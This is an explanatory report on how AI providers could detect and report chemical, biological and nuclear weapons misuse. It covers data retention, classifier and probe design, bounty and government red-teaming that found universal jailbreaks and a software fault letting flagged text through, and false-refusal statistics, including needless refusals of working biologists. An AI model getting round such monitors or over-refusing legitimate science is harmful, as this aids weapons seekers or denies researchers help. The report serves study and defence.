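# Detection and monitoring duties for AI providers against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse

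## What a provider can see and what it could be required to do

Detection and monitoring duties legally require companies that run AI models to look for users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to act on what they find. A chatbot that explains cell culture to a student could also explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon. Detection starts with the conversations themselves, since the company that runs the chatbot often holds a copy of every one. How much a company can detect depends on where the model runs, because several companies may operate between the user and the model, and they have access to different information.

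### Who stands between the user and the model

A developer trains a model. A provider runs it for other people, and can therefore read or log the input (the prompt) and the output. Often one company does both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. But a developer can also supply its model to a reseller, usually a large cloud company, which then becomes the provider. Many companies neither train nor run a model, but build products, such as a research tool for lawyers, that send customers' questions to another company's model through a programming interface, or API.

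Providers can see the most in a chat product, where they have the text, the account's history and whatever the user gave at sign-up. Some business customers can get an exemption called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI does not offer this on its consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

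A provider still receives every prompt sent through an API, but it might not keep the text or know who wrote it. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, answers and the results from its classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs if they take responsibility for their users' conduct. The person typing cannot choose whether the content is kept. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, points out that when a lawyer's application reaches the model through an API, the application's maker controls the retention setting.

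A reseller can prevent a model's developer from seeing any of the text. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud arm AWS offers other companies' models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. AWS's own retention varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it retains only flagged traffic. Under an earlier version of these rules, AWS stored no prompts and gave developers, at most, statistics from its classifiers.

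These arrangements changed quickly during 2026. In June Anthropic imposed a 30-day minimum retention period on every platform for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse only shows across many requests. Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let their data leave AWS's boundary, which InfoQ (2026) noted no earlier model on the service had required. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. Under the compromise described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them, and any flag goes to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. A law that orders "the provider" to report suspicious users would have to specify which of these companies it means, because Anthropic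 may run the search without anyone there reading the text, and the customer storing the logs may employ the suspect.

Someone can also rent a server and install an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the customer uses a managed service, the host may still check the traffic. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks on customised models that run on one such service. On a bare server, prompts do not ordinarily pass through a classifier run by the host, but the host knows who pays and roughly how heavily the machine is being used.

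No provider can monitor a stand-alone agent, meaning an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks on hardware its user controls. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that once an open-weight model's parameters have been released, the developer can no longer enforce monitoring, screen outputs or revoke access, because all of these require a deployment it still controls.

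### What an answer is worth, weapon by weapon

Laboratory skill is the scarce input in biology, because growing and handling a pathogen takes tacit knowledge that people pick up by practice and seldom write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped with digital tasks more than with physical ones, though they also cite researchers who think the field overrates the tacit-knowledge barrier. The physical inputs are comparatively accessible because the equipment and materials overlap with those of ordinary medical research. Companies that make DNA to order are the obvious place for a check, but no law required them to screen their orders when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, surveyed the defences in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

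For chemical weapons, more of the obstacle lies in getting the materials. Information is plentiful. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery program and it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. But making one of these molecules requires precursors, the chemicals that go into it, and governments control trade in many of them. The Australia Group, an informal group of states, coordinates export controls, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member state to demand an inspection in another.

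A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to produce and which the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for and inspects. Governments also classify much of the design knowledge. An answer from a chatbot therefore takes a private person less far here than anywhere else. It also leaves the provider in an awkward position, since staff without a security clearance cannot know exactly which details their detector ought to catch. (A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, likewise depends on getting hold of the material.)

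A provider's checks probably matter most in biology, because physical controls are weakest there. But dangerous questions in biology also look the most like students' questions.

### One request, from training data to the police

Suppose someone opens an account with a chatbot and, over three weeks, asks a string of questions about obtaining and growing a dangerous virus.

A developer can first intervene when it assembles the model's training text, long before a user opens an account. It can remove detailed work on pathogens, a step called data screening. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the difficulty is that vaccine research relies on the same knowledge, and that a model may use harmless material to work out what the developer removed.

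At sign-up, the provider can check the user's location against a list of sanctioned countries or ask for proof of identity. In July 2025 the Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed. These checks link activity to a named person and may deter some people, but users can get around them with a stolen identity, and they exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous.

When the user sends a question, an input classifier can score it before the model answers. The model may decline, because its developer trained it on examples of refusal. If it does answer, an output classifier can check the text and block it. Every company in the Forum includes refusal training and automated checks on inputs and outputs in its published safety framework, so these measures are the closest thing to a common standard. There are known ways to bypass all of them, and they also block working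 biologists. In this case, there may also be no single message across the three weeks that looks like a weapons project, which would make the project harder for classifiers to detect.

In account monitoring, the provider or its software reviews weeks of a user's logs and judges the user by all of that activity. The Forum describes this as a way to find people who gather information systematically even when no individual prompt triggers a filter. Someone must still define a suspicious pattern, and a doctoral student in virology will produce a similar one.

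The Forum notes that an outright refusal may lead a malicious user to vary their approach, making the misuse less visible, and that a provider might monitor some requests instead of refusing them. It also lists an experimental method that slows or degrades answers without telling the user. A legitimate researcher flagged by mistake would then be working from bad information, which seems worse than an honest refusal.

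When the software raises a flag, a human reviewer can confirm or dismiss it. The provider may then close the account, warn other companies or go to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI claims more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, concerned CBRN weapons.

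The remaining points lie outside AI companies, and they apply equally to someone who used a stand-alone agent. A DNA company can check the order and the customer, a seller of specialised equipment can ask who is buying, an automated laboratory can require human approval before it runs an experiment, and customs officers can stop a shipment. Chan and colleagues describe who controls each of these points and where the gaps are. Some hazardous DNA orders escape screening, benchtop DNA synthesizers bypass the supplier's checks, and no binding regime verifies DNA synthesis or access to models. If the chatbot's provider closes the account in March and a DNA company receives an odd order in April, the two companies need a trusted channel to connect the events. The Forum calls building such channels a significant hurdle.

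### Six duties a law could impose

A legislature could impose a duty at almost any point on this path. Six such duties are to refuse, to screen, to monitor, to verify customers, to keep records and to report. People easily confuse them, but a company can fulfil one while neglecting another.

A duty to refuse means that the model must decline certain requests. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with simulated plans for a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the electricity grid. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four refused some requests but later supplied useful material, within 12 hours of testing each one. The GAO did not claim a representative sample, and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered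 anything beyond an ordinary internet search. Neither caveat changes the fact that any monitoring came too late to affect the tests. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

Screening checks each prompt or answer as it passes. A provider can screen thoroughly and still be unable to see how an account is used over time. In August 2026, OpenAI's safety systems evaluated each interaction with zero-retention customers individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios quotes an OpenAI manager on a pattern this misses, in which a user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. OpenAI was testing a replacement that would look across conversations and send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text.

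A duty to monitor would require that longer view, but it would not by itself require the provider to tell anyone what it found. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons in the summer of 2025, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026).

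Verifying customers means establishing who holds an account and, for sensitive uses, why they need it. This does not detect someone else using a verified customer's account. Anthropic reports misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials, and says that such misuse is hard to notice without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

A record-keeping duty requires a company to keep prompts, answers or account data for a set period. Chan and colleagues remark that logs are only as useful as the processes for examining them. Who may examine them matters as much. AWS keeps Fable traffic for a month and does not share it with Anthropic. If one person used Fable both through AWS's Bedrock service and directly through Anthropic, each company could have complete records of its own traffic, but neither could see all of that person's activity.

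Reporting, finally, means telling an authority what the company found. United States law already requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI retains flagged images for that purpose even for customers with zero data retention. It does not keep those customers' text, so it can fully meet this duty and still have no record of a conversation one of them had about a nerve agent. A reporting duty for weapons would have a related problem if it covered only what a company happens to discover, because a company that never looks would have nothing to report.

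### Four measures of a detector

Arguments over these duties are largely about how often detectors make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A developer can estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate on a collection of test prompts before release. Precision also depends on the base rate, which the developer cannot estimate from those prompts.

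## Classifiers that check prompts and answers

A classifier that guards a chatbot is usually a language model itself, often smaller than the one it guards. Its developer has trained it to score how likely a text is to be harmful rather than to reply to it. When the score passes a limit, the provider's software blocks the text. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how it builds such classifiers against CBRN weapons. OpenAI describes a somewhat different design in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

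### How to build and run one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written set of rules, called a constitution, that lists in ordinary language what the model may and may not discuss. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to limit needless refusals by giving the classifier examples of harmless chemistry to contrast with the harmful kind. The rules also make it fairly easy to see what the classifier should block, and the developer can add to them when a new threat appears.

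The next step is to turn the rules into labelled examples, which Anthropic had language models write. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, wrote questions across every category in the rules and then answered them. Another model filtered out any refusals. Software created more examples by translating and rewording these, and a further set simulated attempts to get around the safeguards. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless queries. A company that builds classifiers this way has to keep and secure a model that will answer almost any question about weapons.

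The input classifier can read the whole prompt at once. Checking the output is harder because chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it, so a check that ran only at the end would come too late. Anthropic's output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The score after token t, written p_t, is the estimated probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given only the first t tokens. The software permanently stops the answer at the first token where p_t exceeds the threshold. Because one high score is enough to stop an answer, Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training from each score on its own to the highest score so far, max(p_1, …, p_t).

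A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so someone has to choose where to set it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a test set while keeping false positives under fixed limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot use, they allowed at most half a percentage point more refusals than without the classifiers. On single questions, they allowed up to 5% false positives. These limits determined how sensitive the classifiers could be. A law that required "a classifier" without mentioning a threshold would let the company decide how many harmless requests to block.

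### What Anthropic's first classifiers achieved

Anthropic reported on two systems in early 2025, and their results are easy to mix up. The first was a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons, and people attacked it by hand. Anthropic built the second later, using better methods. It covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it automatically.

To test the prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty programme through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons that the model should refuse. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on the large majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project requires many answers, and a novice cannot tell when one is wrong. A language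 model graded each answer against a checklist of points drawn from answers that a model without safeguards gave to the same question.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half of the unguarded model's detail, and none contained more than five answers that matched its full detail. These results are less impressive than they look, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any company to sell. Testers also may have stopped early, because they earned the money for an answer once it reached half the unguarded model's detail and had little reason to push further.

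One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending up to 128 tokens after the flag. An auditor who tested only the classifier would have missed the fault.

The chemical-weapons system used a smaller and cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both checks. Anthropic generated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons and set aside 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training. The guarded model blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running them added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer.

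The average increase of 0.38 points in false positives covers everyone who uses Claude.ai, most of whom never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions. When they used the improved method with the constitution for all CBRN weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, several times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

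They also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the queries from the bounty programme. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these queries. Refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction came from the classifiers. The starting figure is low because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers, so the answers were often harmless.

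Partial success may be worth little to someone trying to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues model a project as a chain of N steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step, matching their most successful tester. The chance of full detail at every step is then 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They present the model as an illustration. It assumes that all steps are independent and equally difficult, and it leaves out second attempts. An attacker who fails at one step can try again unless the provider notices the failures and closes the account.

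### Cheaper checks that read the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported more attacks on a system built to the 2025 design. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 of these in about 695,000 attempts. Four worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

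Part of the problem was that the output classifier checked the answer without the prompt. A passage can look harmless until it is read with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate checks with one "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Testers found vulnerabilities in it about half as often. But it used a larger model to read the answers, so checking took 50% more compute.

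Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses some extra computing time but does not lead to a refusal. The small classifier needed about a third as much computation as the large one, and about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade therefore needed about 0.43 (0.33 + 0.1) times as much computation as sending everything to the large classifier. The total reduction was greater, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, because they had also moved to a newer model and made their software more efficient.

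After this, the first stage made up 77% of the remaining computation. To reduce it, they replaced the separate model in that stage with a probe, which uses numbers the main language model already produces. As a language model processes text, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. The formula is p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give for the open-weight model Gemma 3, a probe on the largest version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even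 a small version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A probe this simple gives erratic scores, and one odd token can produce a high one. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that only consistently high scores would trigger a flag. They also gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

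On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests, which is a serious drawback because most of the questions it screens will come from scientists and students. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

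In the final system, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

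| System | Computing cost of checks (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

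The cost column compares the checks with each other, not with the cost of running Claude. If the older checks added about as much to that cost as the 23.7% Anthropic reported for its chemical-weapons system, the final system would add less than 1%. This is a rough guess because the two sets of checks used different models. But even if the increase were several times larger, computing cost would be a weak reason for a large provider to object to a screening duty.

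The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the last row is based on a single discovery. If discoveries came at random, the 95% confidence interval for that row's rate would run from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

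Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. This comparison overstates the improvement. The earlier figure came from a different classifier with different rules, and in Cunningham and colleagues' own table the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate, though some refusals will have been correct. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, which still affects many people at the volume of a popular chatbot.

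Probes would also complicate a screening duty because they need the model's activations, so only a company that runs the model can use them. A business that uses someone else's model through an API gets only text, and would have to run a separate, more expensive classifier on it.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code as well as chat, so the monitor scanned the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. In the first stage, a fast classifier detected only whether the content concerned biology. If it did, the content went to a reasoning model, which assigned the answer to a category in a written classification of biological threats.

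The classification has three main levels. The highest covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. The middle level covers detailed help with modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating organism, which vaccine developers may also need. The lowest covers general explanations, which users are allowed to receive. Because the first stage sorts by topic, it also sends a biology student's ordinary homework to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe passes on only exchanges that look like misuse.

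OpenAI tested the first stage on a sample resembling its real traffic, with labels generated by a model. This stage caught 96.0% of the biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set of attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biology experts labelled by hand. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful cases (its sensitivity), and 64.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). OpenAI says it chose to catch more dangerous exchanges even though this meant blocking some safe ones.

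OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate for the monitor. One can work it out from sensitivity S and precision P, but only with the share h of harmful cases in the test set:

false positive rate = S × (1 − P)/P × h/(1 − h)

If half the cases were harmful, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If a fifth were harmful, it flagged about 11%. The test set consisted of the cases most likely to confuse the monitor, so neither figure predicts how it treats ordinary questions, though either would be disastrous across all of ChatGPT's traffic. The results do suggest that legitimate work near the boundary gets blocked fairly often. Without a formal request to count such cases, some people testing the system for OpenAI made 25 submissions about answers that seemed too cautious.

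Those testers were 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of its layers, but none past all of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks on biological questions over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven. AISI had more access than an ordinary attacker, including to the text of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning.

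OpenAI also tested whether the product helped novices when its safeguards were active. People with a background in other sciences took two hour-long quizzes on biological weapons, one with only the internet and other ordinary resources, the other with ChatGPT agent as well. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and it found none. With 33 to 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A one-hour quiz is also a poor substitute for a project that OpenAI expects to take weeks or months.

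### The nuclear classifier

Because so much nuclear design knowledge is secret, Anthropic built its classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported the project in August 2025. NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They had written the list at a level of secrecy that allowed them to share it.

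Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share its secrets, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

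The absence of false positives is limited evidence because the test included few harmless prompts. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the three percentages imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. The test therefore cannot rule out a false positive rate far above the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's newer CBRN system refuses.

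Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it produced some false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were merely discussing them. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as being about current events. Anthropic was using the classifier to identify misuse and could review the flags afterwards, so a false positive did not have to lead to a refusal. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know that it was running. This is some evidence that it works, but the testers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, and Anthropic did not say how many the classifier missed.

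### The safeguards of 2026

By mid-2026, OpenAI was also using activations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, and the two more capable ones, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read activations as the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the software pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. After a false alarm from the activations, users may therefore only have to wait briefly, instead of having the answer blocked immediately. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so a provider would have to repeat the work with every new release. All three models also have a two-stage monitor that works much like the one from 2025. OpenAI kept these safeguards for the updated versions of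 Sol and Luna that it released in August.

In OpenAI's tests without the monitors, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Refusals of harmless questions about advanced biology fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. This trade-off seems worthwhile only if the monitors reliably catch the additional unsafe responses.

Testers still find ways past these safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours, and told OpenAI that it expected further testing to turn up similar ones. As in 2025, AISI could see far more of the system than an outsider could. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch. These results concern cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports no corresponding AISI findings for biology in the same account. OpenAI also reported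 that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is also weak evidence about biology, where the harmful request may be a routine laboratory question.

For biology, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's complete monitor on a set of difficult examples, drawn partly from real traffic and partly from invented conversations. The monitor caught 94.8% of the harmful cases. The check on prompts caught 87.7% and the check on answers caught 89.7%. If both checks had covered the same cases and made their mistakes independently, together they would have missed only about 1.3%. They missed 5.2%, so they probably miss some of the same cases, and a provider should not assume that adding another check of the same kind will catch most of what remains. In a separate early test on scenarios with new kinds of biological threat, the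 safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers had written.

The rise from 83.8% in 2025 to 94.8% does not show that the monitor improved, because OpenAI used different test sets and the older figure covers only the second stage. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as a single category when it decides which safeguards a model needs, but both system cards report monitor results only for biology, with no separate figure for chemical weapons. A regulator could not tell from these results how well the monitor recognises a request about a nerve agent.

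A regulator also could not find out how the improvement affected legitimate users. In 2025 OpenAI published both the monitor's sensitivity and its precision, but for GPT-5.6 it published only the sensitivity. That figure is not enough, because a monitor can reach almost any sensitivity by blocking enough harmless questions.

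## False alarms when real attempts are rare

A regulator who knows only a monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate cannot tell how many of its flags are real. That also depends on how many people are trying to build a weapon, and very few are.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a provider handles N conversations a day, and a share b of them (the base rate) are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier with sensitivity S flags S × b × N of these. The other (1 − b) × N conversations are harmless, and a classifier with false positive rate F flags F × (1 − b) × N of them by mistake. Dividing the real flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

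precision = S × b / (S × b + F × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag.

Suppose that 10 of 100 million conversations a day are real attempts, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 9 of the 10 attempts, but also about 50,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flag in 5,600 is real, a precision of 0.018%. Precision is this low because harmless conversations outnumber real attempts by ten million to one.

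Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one real flag a day, so the false positive rate matters far more. For half of all flags to be real, the classifier could flag only 9 harmless conversations a day, or one in 11 million. Even showing that a classifier was this accurate would be hard. If a test on n cases produces no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. The developer would therefore need to test the classifier on some 33 million conversations known to be harmless, without it flagging any of them.

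Nobody knows the real base rate. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about biological weapons and poisons. Over about a year, that comes to perhaps one to three people a day. The count leaves out anyone OpenAI missed and presumably includes people who were curious or testing the system, so ten real attempts a day is only a rough guess. Even with 1,000 real attempts a day, only about one flag in 57 would be real.

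### What a second check saves

Suppose a second classifier checks the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones. About 8 real flags and 500 false ones remain each day, so precision rises to 1.6%. But the provider loses roughly one more real attempt a day, and the second classifier cannot recover the attempt that the first one missed, because it checks only flagged conversations.

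The second classifier greatly reduces the staff needed. If a person takes ten minutes to review a flag and works eight hours a day, the first classifier's flags would need about 1,040 full-time reviewers, and those left after the second would need 11. (If reviewers work five days a week, covering weekends would raise these numbers to about 1,460 and 15.) Each reviewer on the larger team would read 48 conversations a day and see a real attempt about once every 116 working days. Many of them would probably have stopped reading carefully by then. The team would also read about 50,000 harmless conversations a day, many of which users would have expected to stay private.

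One extra stage could realistically keep only 1% of false flags. Cunningham and colleagues describe a December 2025 trial at Anthropic in which the second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received. But the 0.05% in the example corresponds to the share still flagged after both of Anthropic's stages. To get from 50,000 false flags to 500, Anthropic would need a third check about as selective as its second, and it would have to work on conversations that the first two had already wrongly flagged.

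A second classifier helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, as classifiers often do. Suppose that a fifth of the first classifier's 50,000 false flags are conversations that the second always flags too, perhaps because they are full of pathogen names. The second classifier then flags all 10,000 of these and 1% of the other 40,000, which leaves 10,400 false flags and work for about 217 reviewers instead of 11. A developer therefore has to measure the second classifier on the first one's false alarms. A test on ordinary conversations would make it look better than it is, since most of them contain nothing that could trigger a false flag.

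Pairing a classifier with a probe reduces the overlap in errors, but Cunningham and colleagues tested this on attacks. Their result is therefore better evidence about which attacks both detectors miss than about which harmless conversations both flag.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* suggests one reason why classifiers might share false alarms. When LatchBio tested AI agents on biology tasks, refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology. A harmless task with alarming keywords could trigger a refusal, while a hazard inside a data file went unnoticed. Two classifiers that both react to wording will flag many of the same harmless researchers.

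### Why published error rates are hard to compare

Anthropic's 0.05% includes any queries that the system was right to flag, so it is not a false positive rate. To calculate that rate, someone would have to decide what counts as harmful and then label the flagged queries.

There are at least two reasonable definitions of a false alarm: a flag on text that doesn't break the classifier's content rules, or a flag on someone who doesn't want to build a weapon. A student who asks for forbidden details out of curiosity is a correct flag under the first definition and a false alarm under the second. Requests for forbidden content could easily be thousands of times more common than real attempts, and the same set of flags would then have respectable precision under the first definition and terrible precision under the second. Developers' published tests mostly use the first definition, although the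 police would care about the second.

The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless traffic is used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. On Anthropic's own traffic, one system refused about twice as many queries as the other. If a regulator required every company to meet the same limit on the same public dataset, false alarm rates for real users could still be quite different.

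A false-flag rate also looks smaller when it is measured per query than per person. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, someone who sent 1,000 queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one. In practice, false flags cluster among certain users, so most people would never get one, while a microbiologist might get them every week.

Researchers can measure both kinds of error on the same set of invented test prompts, but the results depend on who wrote the prompts. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 biology prompts in three sets. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts for all general users. It should refuse another 149, on dual-use research, for the public but could answer them for verified researchers. It should answer the remaining 144 for everyone, including some that touch on risky subjects without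 asking for anything dangerous. Whether refusing a dual-use prompt is a mistake therefore depends on who is asking, and the prompt alone does not identify the user.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind this test, used it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI had reported that its biology monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful cases. Either result alone would give a very different impression of the product, but the two do not necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI and SecureBio chose different examples and may differ on which biology is dangerous.

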